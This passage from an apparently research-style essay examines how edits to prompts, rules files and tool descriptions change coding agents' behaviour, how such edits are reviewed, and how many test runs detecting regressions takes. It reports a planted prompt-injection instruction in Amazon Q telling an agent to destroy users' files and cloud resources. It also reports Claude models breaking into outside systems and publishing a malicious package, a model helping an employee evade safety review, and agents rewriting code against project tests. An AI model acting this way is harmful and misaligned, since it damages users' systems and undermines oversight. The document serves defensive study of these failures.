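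Zhang and colleagues measured large gains from adding rules, but against an unreliable baseline. Claude Code solved 50.0% of the tasks without rules and 63.8% with either an expert's selection of rules or a random one. Rules for the wrong kind of software helped about as much as rules for the right kind. They conclude that the presence of rules matters more than their content, perhaps because any set of rules prompts the model to work more carefully. But all seven sets were compared with the same single round of runs without rules, so if that round scored low by chance, all seven would look helpful. In their next experiment, which averaged three rounds, the agent solved 60.3% of the same tasks without rules and between 59% and 67% with one to fifty rules.

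Other evidence suggests that content does matter. In *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 46% of the tasks in one benchmark with automatically refined rules and 31% with human-written rules.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the same rules individually and in combination. Removing the rule against installing new dependencies from a set of 18 made the results worse, so the rule seemed to help. When it was the only rule, it seemed to harm performance, because the agent failed 4 of 17 tasks that it had reliably solved before. But the agent also failed 2 of those 17 when it repeated them without any rules, and the effect of removing the rule from the full set was well within chance. The results illustrate how a rule's effect could depend on the other rules in the prompt, but they don't establish that this happened here.

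### The same file in different agents

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents the same 278-word rules file and scored their work with hidden tests. Three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points, but Codex CLI's fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

Two of the rules conflicted. One told the agents to add idempotency keys, which are codes that prevent a program from processing the same request, such as a payment, twice. The other told them to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't ask for the keys. Codex CLI treated the keys as a requirement, while the other three agents followed the task. With a neutral file of the same length, Codex CLI passed every test, so the mere presence of a file wasn't the cause.

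Dhuri accepts that both readings are defensible and that the tests give credit for only one. Each agent also did each task only once per condition, and the loss came from six of twelve small projects. The result shows that one unclear line can lower one agent's score by a third and barely affect three others, but not that Codex CLI is generally worse with rules files.

The agents in Xu and Wu's experiment also reacted differently to the same outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI mentioned it in only two of 80, and in 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file. The project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

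These comparisons don't isolate the model, because each agent also has its own harness. Claude Code's harness adds a statement before the instruction file that the file overrides any default behaviour, and Codex CLI's doesn't. An experiment to measure the effect of the weights has to change the model and keep the prompt fixed.

### What a prompt leaves unstated

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) study a problem they call underspecification. A prompt is underspecified if it omits an essential requirement, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. For example, if a travel assistant's prompt doesn't mention visas, an itinerary complies with or without a visa reminder.

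The study used 60 requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated only ten of the 20 requirements for its task. A script or a language model then checked every reply against all 20. In a sample that a person also checked, the language model's verdicts matched the person's about 96% of the time.

The first three models were Llama 3.3 and a version of GPT-4o, both from 2024, and o3-mini from early 2025. In 41.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on formatting (70.7%) and worst on requirements that apply only in some situations (22.9%), such as warning about the weather when it could affect the user's plans.

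Yang and colleagues then compared three versions of GPT-4o, released between May and November 2024, and three versions of Llama 3. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20 percentage points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August versions of GPT-4o, compliance with the requirement that a product description be easy to skim fell by 48% on average. Developers using the May version might have credited their prompt for skimmable text that came mostly from the model's default behavior.

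Such a loss is easy to miss. If a requirement applies to a share $p_r$ of requests, the model violates it in a share $p_v$ of those, and a reader notices a share $p_n$ of the violations, the number of replies someone must read to have a 95% chance of spotting the problem is

$$N = \frac{\log(1 - 0.95)}{\log(1 - p_r\, p_v\, p_n)}$$

For a requirement that applies to one request in five and fails half the time, $N$ is 29, even if the reader notices every violation. Few developers will read 29 replies for each requirement after each update.

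Stating every requirement in the prompt doesn't solve the problem either. The models met 98.7% of requirements when a prompt stated only one. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted. For example, asking for an explanation that a beginner could follow made the models less likely to describe how the code handles errors. The models also met other requirements less often without any obvious conflict, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the models struggled to follow so many instructions at once.

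All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. The paper also reports similar results for two more tasks, health advice and lesson planning, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model from 2025. On the two extra tasks, compliance fell sharply after an update for 4.3% of unstated requirements, compared with 2.3% of stated ones. Newer models can probably follow longer lists of requirements and guess more of what developers want, since the stronger models in the study already guessed more. It is less clear that updates have become safer, because a more capable model can still behave differently from its predecessor. The main experiments tested single replies, not agents that call tools over many steps.

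### Instructions written for older models

Some instructions stop being useful or start to do harm when the model changes. In its function-calling guide, as quoted by Microsoft, OpenAI recommends putting examples in tool descriptions but warns that they may make reasoning models perform worse. A developer who switches to a model that reasons before it answers may therefore need to remove examples that helped the earlier model.

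Zhang and colleagues expect instructions about how to code, such as style rules, to lose value as models learn good practice in training. They expect prohibitions that reflect a project's own priorities to stay useful longer, because a model has no other way to know those priorities. In their experiment with 18 rules, the three whose removal clearly hurt performance were all prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", while the four whose removal helped were all positive instructions, such as following the existing code style. But only one of the seven differences was significant on its own, and the experiment used a single model. Testing whether rules lose value as models improve would require trying the same rules on an older model and a newer one.

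Yang and colleagues' results support removing some requirements from prompts. The models they tested met about 65% of the requirements taken from real prompts even when those requirements were left unstated. When a search program chose which requirements to state for Llama 3.3, the model's accuracy rose by 3.8 points on average and the prompts became more than 40% shorter. However, the program chose requirements for that model only. A line that is redundant today may be needed to maintain the behaviour after the next model update, so a developer who deletes it should keep testing for the behaviour.

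Old text tends to stay. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools had never changed after their first version. Hong and colleagues found that faults in skill files rarely disappear once introduced.

MCP server developers face a further difficulty because old and new models receive the same tool description. Microsoft suggests that developers publish which models they have tested, and that tool directories could offer different versions of a description for different models.

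### A repository in which nothing changes

Imagine the share-price agent from the earlier examples runs on a hosted model, which its code requests by a general name. The tool's docstring still contains the sentence "You may ask the user to confirm the company first." On Monday, a user asks how Delta has done over the last month, and the agent asks whether the user means Delta Air Lines or Delta Electronics. On Tuesday night, the provider points the general name at a newer version of the model. On Wednesday, another user asks the same question, and the agent fetches the airline's prices without asking which company the user means.

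No file in the repository has changed between the two days, so there is no edit to review. The type checker, the linter and the schema check give the same results because those results depend only on the files. Comparing the description with the code would also find nothing new, unless the comparison used a language model that had been updated.

The new model's behaviour also complies with the docstring, because "may" permits both replies. Whether the change is a fault depends on a requirement that nobody wrote down. If many users mean the electronics company, the agent now gives them the wrong prices, but if nearly all of them mean the airline, the change spares them a needless question. Changing "may" to "must" would make the developers' intention clear and probably make the behaviour more stable, but Yang and colleagues found that compliance with stated requirements can also drop after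 an update.

### Pinning the model version

A programmer might reply that this is an ordinary dependency problem. Programs also break when a library changes, so developers record exact library versions. They can do the same with a model by requesting it under a dated name. Updating the model then requires an edit to the repository, and the developers can test the agent before accepting the change.

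This is good practice and would have prevented the change in the Delta example, but it keeps only one part of the system fixed. An MCP server can still change its descriptions, and 226 of the servers in Microsoft's survey declared that their list of tools might change while they were running. An update to the harness can change the system prompt or the way it presents tools. Xu and Wu switched off Claude Code's automatic updates during their experiment for a similar reason.

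It can also be hard to tell which model ran. Dhuri ran one agent with the general model name `deepseek-chat`, and neither its output nor the run records showed which version was used. For Gemini CLI, Dhuri requested one specific model, but in 62 steps the logs listed two. A harness may also pass part of the work to another model. In Gloaguen and colleagues' trial, Claude Code could hand smaller jobs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Haiku 4.5, so a developer would need to pin both models.

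Pinning the model doesn't make an agent's behaviour repeatable. Zhang and colleagues used the same model throughout, and their agent still failed two of 17 tasks that it had previously solved every time. A developer who runs a task once before an edit and once after it can easily mistake this variation for an effect of the edit.

Pinning a hosted model to one version also works only as long as the provider keeps that version available. When the provider withdraws it, the developers have to move to another version, and if they have skipped several, they face all the accumulated changes at once. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep the same weights indefinitely, but it gives up the improvements in newer models.

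## How prompt changes are reviewed today

Suppose a programmer changes "may" to "must" in the stock tool's docstring, so that the agent always confirms the company before it fetches a price. A reviewer can ask about authorisation (was this person allowed to change the text?), wording (does the new sentence mean what the programmer intended?) and effect (what will the agent now do?). The reviewer can usually check authorisation in the access records and judge the wording by reading it carefully, but someone has to run the agent to learn the effect.

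Reviewers of ordinary code can usually tell what a line does by reading it, because the programming language fixes its effect. When they review a prompt the same way, their approval seems to cover its effect but covers only its wording.

### What repositories record

The baseline data on how developers change prompts predates most of today's agents. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida et al., 2024) collected 1,262 prompt changes from 243 open-source Python projects, up to August 2024. Additions made up 30% of the edits, changes of meaning 26%, rephrasings 17% and removals 9%. Of the edits to a particular component of a prompt, 60% were to an instruction or constraint. Developers almost never changed the core task.

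The researchers classed an edit as a rephrasing if they thought it kept the same meaning. Such an edit could still change a model's behaviour, because models can respond differently to parameter names that a person would treat as near-synonyms.

Developers rarely recorded what they were trying to achieve. Of 931 commit messages, only 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt, and most of those were as vague as "Update prompts". Only 62 (6.7%) gave any detail. Reviewers can't check whether a prompt's wording matches its author's intention if the author didn't record it.

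Some edits also made prompts contradict themselves. In one, a programmer cut the number of lines of code to generate at a time from 400 to 150 at the top of the prompt, but left a request for the next 400 lines at the bottom. Tafreshipour and colleagues had a language model look for such conflicts. It flagged 205 changes, and two researchers confirmed 15 of them. That is just over 1% of all the changes, but the researchers didn't check the ones the model hadn't flagged, so the true figure may be higher.

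The researchers then tried to check whether prompt changes had worked. Only seven of the 101 projects with documented changes had tests or example inputs that the researchers could run. The model's responses changed as intended in four projects, stayed the same in two and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven projects are too few to estimate a success rate. The more useful finding is that outsiders could rarely check the changes at all, although some developers may have had private tests.

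A more recent study, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026), covers agents with far more users. It captured the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. The instructions or tool definitions changed between consecutive releases 29% of the time. For the four open-source agents, the study traced the changes to 496 pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can discuss before accepting them) and separate commits. Developers gave some reason for 90% of these, but explained the change to the text itself in only 48%. The other explanations covered only the accompanying code, such as a new feature.

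This looks like a better record than in 2024, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Paixão and colleagues also read pull request descriptions, review discussions and linked issues, and the agents they studied have professional teams behind them. Within their data, using pull requests does seem to matter, since developers gave no reason in 38% of the commits made outside a pull request, compared with 7% of the pull requests.

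When developers explained a change to the text, they most often described the behaviour they wanted. One pull request for Gemini CLI was meant to stop the agent from editing files when the user had only asked a question, which gives a reviewer something specific to test. Developers rarely mentioned safety, citing it for 13 of the 496 changes and for only two of the 24 explained changes to rules about permissions and hard-to-reverse operations. They may have had it in mind without writing it down. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), which covers 750,898 commits to 84,200 skills, similarly reports that most maintenance improves what a skill does or makes it easier to find, while reliability and risk get limited attention.

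The reason for adding a line to a prompt matters later, when someone wants to delete it. According to interviews in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), long prompts often grow as teams add guardrails, exceptions and policies. Without a record of the reason for a rule, a maintainer can't tell whether it still protects users or only works around a fault in an old model.

*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) classes 48.2% of changes to GitHub Copilot instruction files as reactive, meaning they are associated with problems such as agent errors. It recommends that maintainers find out whether the instructions contributed to a failure before adding a rule. It also recommends naming the people responsible for reviewing the file, and rechecking it at regular intervals and after agent errors or relevant changes to the repository. Nobody has yet tested whether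 these practices help.

### When the changed text is not in the diff

Reviewers usually work from a diff, which shows the lines an edit adds or removes. For embedded text, the diff can be misleading. Paixão and colleagues found that a developer can replace a model's instructions by editing one line of code that selects a different prompt file. Neither prompt file changes, so the diff shows none of the new instructions. The text may also come from another software package, or a setting may determine whether the harness sends it. Tracing these dependencies was hard enough that the researchers used an AI agent to do it.

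If a team requires approval only for changes to its system prompt, much of the text sent to the model can still change without approval. In the latest Claude Code release in the study, tool definitions took up 77% of the first request and the system prompt 13%. One tool's description was longer than all the instruction text outside the tool definitions.

*Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that Codex gets its prompts from a server, with a different one for each model. OpenAI can presumably change these prompts without releasing a new version of the software, so rules for approving changes to the repository would have to cover the server too. The prompt for GPT-5.2 included a rule against committing code that is missing from the prompt for GPT-5.5. A user who relied on that rule would have had to compare the two prompts to notice the change.

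### What the tests cover

Tests could show the effect of a prompt change, but developers write few tests for prompts. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications. It classified 377 test functions sampled from the frameworks and 382 from the applications by what each one tested. About 1% tested a prompt, while 30% in the frameworks and 39% in the applications tested tools, parsers and similar resources.

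A count of test functions may understate what projects do, because a single benchmark run can exercise a prompt more thoroughly than many small tests. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) looked for any sign of testing in 157 popular agent projects. They found conventional tests in 87.3% and some form of evaluation, benchmark or adversarial test in 49.7%. Gemini CLI, for instance, has evaluations that check whether the agent chooses the expected sequence of tools. Such an evaluation could reveal a harmful prompt edit only if someone runs it after the edit, and Dai and colleagues recorded whether these tests exist but not when they are run.

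Developers have practical reasons to test other parts of an agent before its prompts. An ordinary unit test takes milliseconds and gives the same result each time, while an agent may answer the same request in several acceptable ways. Many developers therefore replace the model with a stand-in that returns a fixed reply. This is sensible for testing the harness, but the test will pass whatever the prompt contains, because the prompt never reaches a model.

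Alternatively, a second model can judge the agent's replies. Such judges have biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and Hasan and colleagues cite a cost of nearly $79 per 1,000 evaluations with a top reasoning model. They suggest cheaper judges, sampling and overnight runs, so that the tests don't delay every edit.

A prompt change can also expose faults in the code that handles the model's replies. If a new instruction changes the form of those replies, they may trigger code that no test has run. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge et al., 2026) found that the existing tests of ten agents ran an average of 44% of the lines that depend on model output, ranging from 5% for RD-Agent to 93% for Kimi Code.

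Even with good tests, a team has to decide which changes in the agent's behavior count as failures. After the edit from "may" to "must", the stock agent might ask a user who types "Apple" whether they mean the technology company. The new instruction requires that question, but users may find it tiresome. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda that grew out of a workshop, lists how to define a regression in such systems as an open problem.

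A reviewer's good opinion of a rule is weak evidence about its effect, because sensible-looking additions to a prompt can do unexpected harm. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), stricter instructions about output format improved data extraction, but several sets of general-purpose rules lowered scores on a task that required answers with citations from retrieved documents. The experiments used models run locally, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models.

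### Changes without approval at xAI

In February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, contained an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote on X that an employee had added it without asking for approval, believing it would help. The company removed it after users objected. The instruction was clear enough that anyone at xAI who read it beforehand could have rejected it without running a test.

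On May 14, Grok started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. The next day, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but said someone had bypassed it. Its statement didn't name the person or quote the new wording. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether that person wanted Grok to raise the subject everywhere, or wanted it only to take a position when a user asked about it and didn't intend the wider effect.

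xAI promised to add checks that would prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so that the public could comment on every change.

xAI opened the public repository within days. That July, after Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X, readers could see in the repository that xAI had removed a line encouraging politically incorrect claims. But xAI later blamed different text. It said that an update to other code had added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt for 16 hours, and that engineers had to run ablations to find out which lines were responsible. If so, reading the current prompt file was not enough to know what the model had received. Outsiders can't confirm that the repository contains every change, because they can't see the requests the model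 receives.

### An outsider's instruction in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant with an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, an outsider added code to the extension's public repository, including an instruction for an AI agent to destroy users' files and cloud resources. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes this to an access token (a password for programs) with overly broad permissions. The release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. The bulletin doesn't mention anyone reviewing the code before the release.

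AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running and changing customers' systems. The instruction was unmistakably worded, and the error had nothing to do with its wording. Nobody knows what would have happened without the error, since the model might have refused to follow the instruction. A syntax checker could have flagged the error but not the purpose of the text, and a well-meaning developer who fixed only the error would have made the attack more dangerous.

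AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. These measures address who can change the extension and remove the bad version. They were enough because nobody needed an experiment to decide whether the instruction belonged there.

### An approved line in Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic approved a length limit for Claude Code and added it to the prompt. The limit told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final reply, unless the task required more detail. This wording matched what its writers intended. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the new Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, which helped it with hard problems but used more tokens.

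Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks and found no decline in the evaluations it ran. It released the line on April 16, together with Opus 4.7. The company was already investigating complaints that Claude Code had gotten worse. It had traced earlier problems to a lower default setting for how much the model reasons and to a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and fixed both by April 10.

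During the investigation, engineers ran ablations on the system prompt with a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

The original tests were evidently too narrow. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation that showed the drop or explain how the limit caused it. One plausible explanation is that the model also uses the text between tool calls as working notes, which it rereads at later steps. A 25-word limit might do no harm on a short task but force the model to omit something important on a long one. If so, evaluations made up mostly of easier tasks would have missed the problem.

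The rest of the prompt may also have hidden the drop. Anthropic states that the line reduced coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so a test's result could depend on which of those changes were present. Many employees were using versions of Claude Code built for testing new features instead of the version that customers had. A 3% drop is also small enough to be mistaken for ordinary variation between runs.

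The bug that deleted the model's reasoning, by contrast, was a fault in ordinary code. It got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal use, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. Code reviewers misjudge effects too, but in this case there was a mistake that a reader could find. The code was supposed to clear old reasoning once after a long pause, but it did so on every later turn. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 the original pull requests and the related repositories, the model found the bug by reading them, although Opus 4.6 did not. The length limit contained no comparable mistake, so a more careful reading would probably have ended in the same approval.

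Anthropic promised several controls in response:

| Promised control | What it could have done about the length limit |
|---|---|
| Run a broad set of evaluations, for each model, on every change to the system prompt | Revealed the drop before release, provided that the set included the right evaluation |
| Continue ablations of individual lines | Separated the line's effect from that of other prompt changes |
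| Build tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit | Probably little, since the line was already easy to read |
| Add guidance to the project's CLAUDE.md file so that changes meant for one model apply only to that model | Spared users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, who also received the line |
| Use waiting periods, more evaluations and gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable | Given the drop time to show up while fewer users had the line |
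| Have more employees use the exact public version | Exposed them to the same combination of instructions as customers |
| Improve the company's code review tool | Nothing, because this was a response to the reasoning bug |

The broad evaluations are the most important of these because they apply to every prompt change. The waiting periods and gradual release depend on someone recognising beforehand that a change might make the model less capable. Anthropic had a warning sign in this case, because it knew that longer output helped Opus 4.7 with hard problems, but another harmful line could look unrelated to capability. The guidance in CLAUDE.md is itself embedded text, and a coding agent may not follow it.

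Access control would have addressed the failures at xAI and Amazon. A technical block on changing Grok's prompt without a second person's approval would have stopped the employees' edits, unless the second person agreed with them. A token with narrower permissions would have kept the outsider's code out of the Amazon Q extension. These measures take little effort and protect against some of the worst text that could reach an agent. They would not have stopped the length limit in Claude Code, because people with the authority to approve it had done so.

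## What reviewing for behavioural effect would require

To approve the effect of changing "may" to "must" in the stock tool's docstring, as well as the wording, a colleague has to know the purpose of the edit, which model will read it, and everything else that model will read with it. Someone then has to run the agent with the old and new text on tasks that weren't used to write the edit, and the team has to release the change in stages it can reverse. Skipping any of these steps lets some harmful edits through.

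### The intended effect and what must not change

A test needs some result that would count as a failure. The author of the edit could file a note like this one with it (the percentages are invented):

```text
Change:     "may ask" -> "must ask" in get_historical_stock_prices
Intended:   if a name fits several listed companies, the agent asks
            which one (now 60% of such requests, target 95%)
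Must stay:  no question if the user gives a ticker symbol
            same period requested for "last month"
            no fall in the share of tasks completed
Models:     exact version names
```

Writing the note shows that "must" is too strong, because the new docstring requires the agent to ask a question even when the user types "AAPL". The author can fix that before anyone runs the agent.

The "must stay" lines are needed because an edit can change an agent's behaviour without changing its score. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) distinguishes a prompt's effect from its quality. One prompt may lead a model to look harder for evidence against a claim than another, even if both produce the same number of correct answers.

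Side effects can also be far from anything the author had in mind. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent look for unexpected behaviour in open-weight models and test possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, a model invented a file name for a tool call. The agent traced this to a system prompt rule to reply with "NO other text". Without the rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. In another case, the agent attributed a model's willingness to help an employee get round a safety review to a line about being "direct, honest, and bold".

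Nobody writing a formatting rule would think to check whether the agent invents file names, so a list of behaviours written for one edit will be incomplete. Keeping a standing list, checking it for every edit and adding each unexpected behaviour the team finds can partly make up for this.

### The whole input and the exact model

Karvonen and colleagues also describe a failure that a reviewer would struggle to find in a diff. A user asked the model Gemma 3 what kinds of goals Twitch streamers set, without naming a channel. Gemma called a tool for looking up a channel's goals and passed the channel name "xqc". That name appeared only once in the prompt, as the default value of a parameter in a different tool. When the researchers changed that default, the behaviour disappeared.

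The reviewer should therefore compare rendered contexts. The harness can write out the full request it would send for a few typical tasks, once with the old code and once with the new. This takes almost no work, and it reveals a switched prompt file or a docstring that never reaches the model. For tools from third-party servers, the harness can store the descriptions the team tested and warn the team when a server sends different ones.

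The experiment also has to use the complete prompt, because lines can affect one another. A prompt of $k$ blocks has $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, since each block can pair with $k-1$ others and this counts every pair twice. For the 56 blocks into which Mason divided the Claude Code prompt, that gives

$$\frac{56 \times 55}{2} = 1{,}540$$

pairs that might interact, and 27,720 groups of three. Mason's labels can narrow down which pairs might contradict each other, but lines can also interact without contradicting each other.

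A team that tests an edit inside the complete prompt doesn't have to work through these pairs, because the agent reads the edited block together with all 55 others. The result holds only for that prompt, so the team has to rerun its standing tests after it edits any other block.

The effect of a tool's wording can also depend on the model. Anthropic compared tool names that begin with the service's name, such as `asana_search`, with names that end with it. The choice had a noticeable effect on its evaluations, and the effect varied between models. If an agent runs on three models, the team needs three sets of results, each labelled with the exact model version.

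### How many runs

Suppose the agent completes 70% of its tasks with the old text and 67% with the new. How many runs would it take to notice? By convention, the test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time when an edit has no effect, and should detect a real fall of this size 80% of the time (80% power). For success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent runs needed for each version is

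$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The terms in square brackets measure how much the outcome varies from run to run. The difference in the denominator is squared, so detecting a fall half as large takes four times as many runs. Here,

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.2100 + 0.2211)}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}760$$

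or 7,520 runs for the two versions together.

Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce this number considerably. Tasks that both versions solve, or that both fail, give no information about which version is better. Only the share with different outcomes, $\psi$, adds noise. If the fall is $\delta$, the number of tasks is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\psi}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.10}{0.03^2} \approx 870$$

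when outcomes differ on 10% of tasks. In that case the new text loses 6.5% of the tasks and gains 3.5%.

The 10% is an assumption and can be badly wrong. If the agent had the same 70% chance of success on every task, outcomes would differ by chance alone on more than 40% of them, and the formula would give about 3,770 tasks, so pairing would save nothing. Pairing helps only when some tasks are reliably easy and others reliably hard. A team can estimate $\psi$ by running the unchanged agent twice.

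Hasan and colleagues' figure of $75 to $600 for one run of a 231-task benchmark works out at about $0.32 to $2.60 per task. At those prices, the comparisons cost:

| Fall in success to detect | Total runs | Cost for one model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 67%, independent runs | 7,520 | $2,400 to $19,500 |
| 70% to 67%, paired tasks, 10% differing | 1,740 | $560 to $4,500 |
| 70% to 60%, independent runs | about 710 | $230 to $1,800 |
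| 70% to 36%, independent runs | 60 | $20 to $160 |

A test that is too small can make a harmful change look safe. With 231 paired tasks and the same 10%, a team has only about a 30% chance of detecting a three-point fall. Even if both versions solved exactly the same number of tasks, the 95% confidence interval would extend about four points in each direction. A finding of "no significant difference" would not rule out a loss larger than the 3% that led Anthropic to withdraw its length limit for Claude Code, if that figure means percentage points, so a review should report the interval as well as whether the difference was significant.

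Running each of 200 tasks nineteen times measures the agent's average on those tasks precisely, but they may not resemble the tasks that users bring.

Checking a whole list of protected conduct takes more tasks than checking one item. If a team tests 20 independent items at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 20. Detecting a three-point change in any one item then takes about 1,660 paired tasks instead of 870.

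### Rare and serious conduct

Suppose an agent completes 300 test runs without deleting a file it shouldn't. If the true rate of wrongful deletions is $p$ per run, the chance of 300 clean runs is $(1-p)^{300}$. This stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 1%, so the test can't rule out one wrongful deletion per hundred runs. In general, $n$ clean runs rule out only rates above about $3/n$.

Irregular put the rate of incidents like the 2026 break-ins at below one in 10,000 simulations. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without an incident, and testing whether an edit has doubled such a rate takes about 235,000 runs per version. According to Anthropic, the runs in which its models broke into outside systems each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. At ten hours a run, even 30,000 runs would take about 34 years of machine time.

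Instead, a team can put the agent in a situation that makes the bad conduct likely. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had published its malicious package. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. About a dozen runs per version are enough to detect a difference of that size. But such a test doesn't measure how often the situation comes up, and someone has to think of the situation first.

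Logs of real runs can show behaviour that nobody thought to test for. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It covered far more behaviour than any test could, but only after the behaviour had occurred.

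### Fresh tasks and a way back

A developer who rewrites a description until the agent passes 20 tasks has fitted the description to those tasks. Testing on held-out tasks, as Anthropic did for its rewritten tools, guards against this, but the held-out tasks become less useful each time the team revises the description after looking at the failures. The description is gradually fitted to those tasks too, so the team needs a supply of new ones.

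The tasks also have to be hard enough. Anthropic's example of a weak task is scheduling a meeting next week with someone whose email address is given. A stronger version asks the agent to schedule the meeting, attach the notes from the last planning meeting and reserve a room. For the stock tool, a useful set would include ambiguous company names, ticker symbols and names like "Apple" that are ambiguous only in theory, because a set of only ambiguous names would reward an agent that asks for clarification every time.

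Anthropic also recommends recording the number of tool calls, running time, token use and errors along with success. Reviewers can use these figures to check whether an edit such as a length limit produces the saving it was meant to.

Even a good set of tasks samples only situations the team could imagine, so a cautious team first releases the new text to a small share of users. If an agent handles 100,000 sessions a day, 1% of them adds up to 3,760 in less than four days. The harness should record which version of the text each session used, and the team should be able to restore the old text without waiting for the next code release.

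The record matters most when several changes overlap. The three changes behind the complaints about Claude Code affected different parts of its traffic on different schedules. Together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first found hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

### Predicting the effect by reading

All this is necessary because even a careful reader can't reliably predict what a prompt will do. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote system prompts for a chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy. Their predictions correlated with the researchers' measurements inside the model for all fifteen traits that could be analysed, but participants overestimated the desirable traits and underestimated the undesirable ones. Authors who review their own prompts may well make the same error.

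An explanation from the model can make readers more confident without making them much more accurate. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. They were right 61.4% of the time without the model's explanation of its earlier answer and 63.4% with it. With 700 questions, that gain could easily be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

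Neither experiment had programmers predict the effect of editing a tool description, so both are indirect evidence. Predicting that effect in code review seems, if anything, harder, because an agent takes many steps and the reviewer wants to know about small changes in how often a behaviour occurs.

### Models as reviewers

Karvonen and colleagues tested something much closer to review. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it for the probability that the edit would change a certain behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. In one such edit, the researchers renamed the parameters of the function `randomNum(max, min)` in a short program to `a` and `b`. Gemma described the function's range wrongly in 26 of 30 replies before the edit and in one of 30 after it.

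Opus rated an edit that changed the behaviour as more likely to matter than one that didn't about 81% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did equally well. Opus gave the correct yes-or-no answer for 73% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 74% of those that didn't.

This is well above chance, but the researchers made the question easier than a real review. They counted an edit as effective only if it moved the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective only if it moved it by at most 15, so a fall from 70% to 67% would have counted as no effect. They left out edits that fell between those thresholds and cases without a coherent cause.

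Most real edits probably have no large effect, which makes the reviewer's warnings less reliable. If one edit in 20 has an effect of this size, a reviewer with the same accuracy flags

$$0.05 \times 0.73 + 0.95 \times 0.26 \approx 28\%$$

of all edits, and only about one warning in eight is right. Its approval lowers the chance of a large effect from 5% to about 2%. Wording also influences the reviewer itself, as it did when DCIChecker's two prompts gave different verdicts on the same tools.

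Asking the model that will read the prompt is no better. Karvonen and colleagues planted hints in questions and asked two models whether removing the hint would change their answer. Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost always answered no, regardless of whether the answer would change. After training on thousands of such experiments, both models came close to Opus on most measures. But a model trained to predict its own behaviour did no better than a different model trained on the same data, so there was no sign that it had special access to information about itself.

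*Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026) tries a less demanding approach, looking for features of a prompt's wording that predict how well it will work. Some features predict performance across models, others only for a particular model. Learning which ones still predict performance on a new model would require new experiments.

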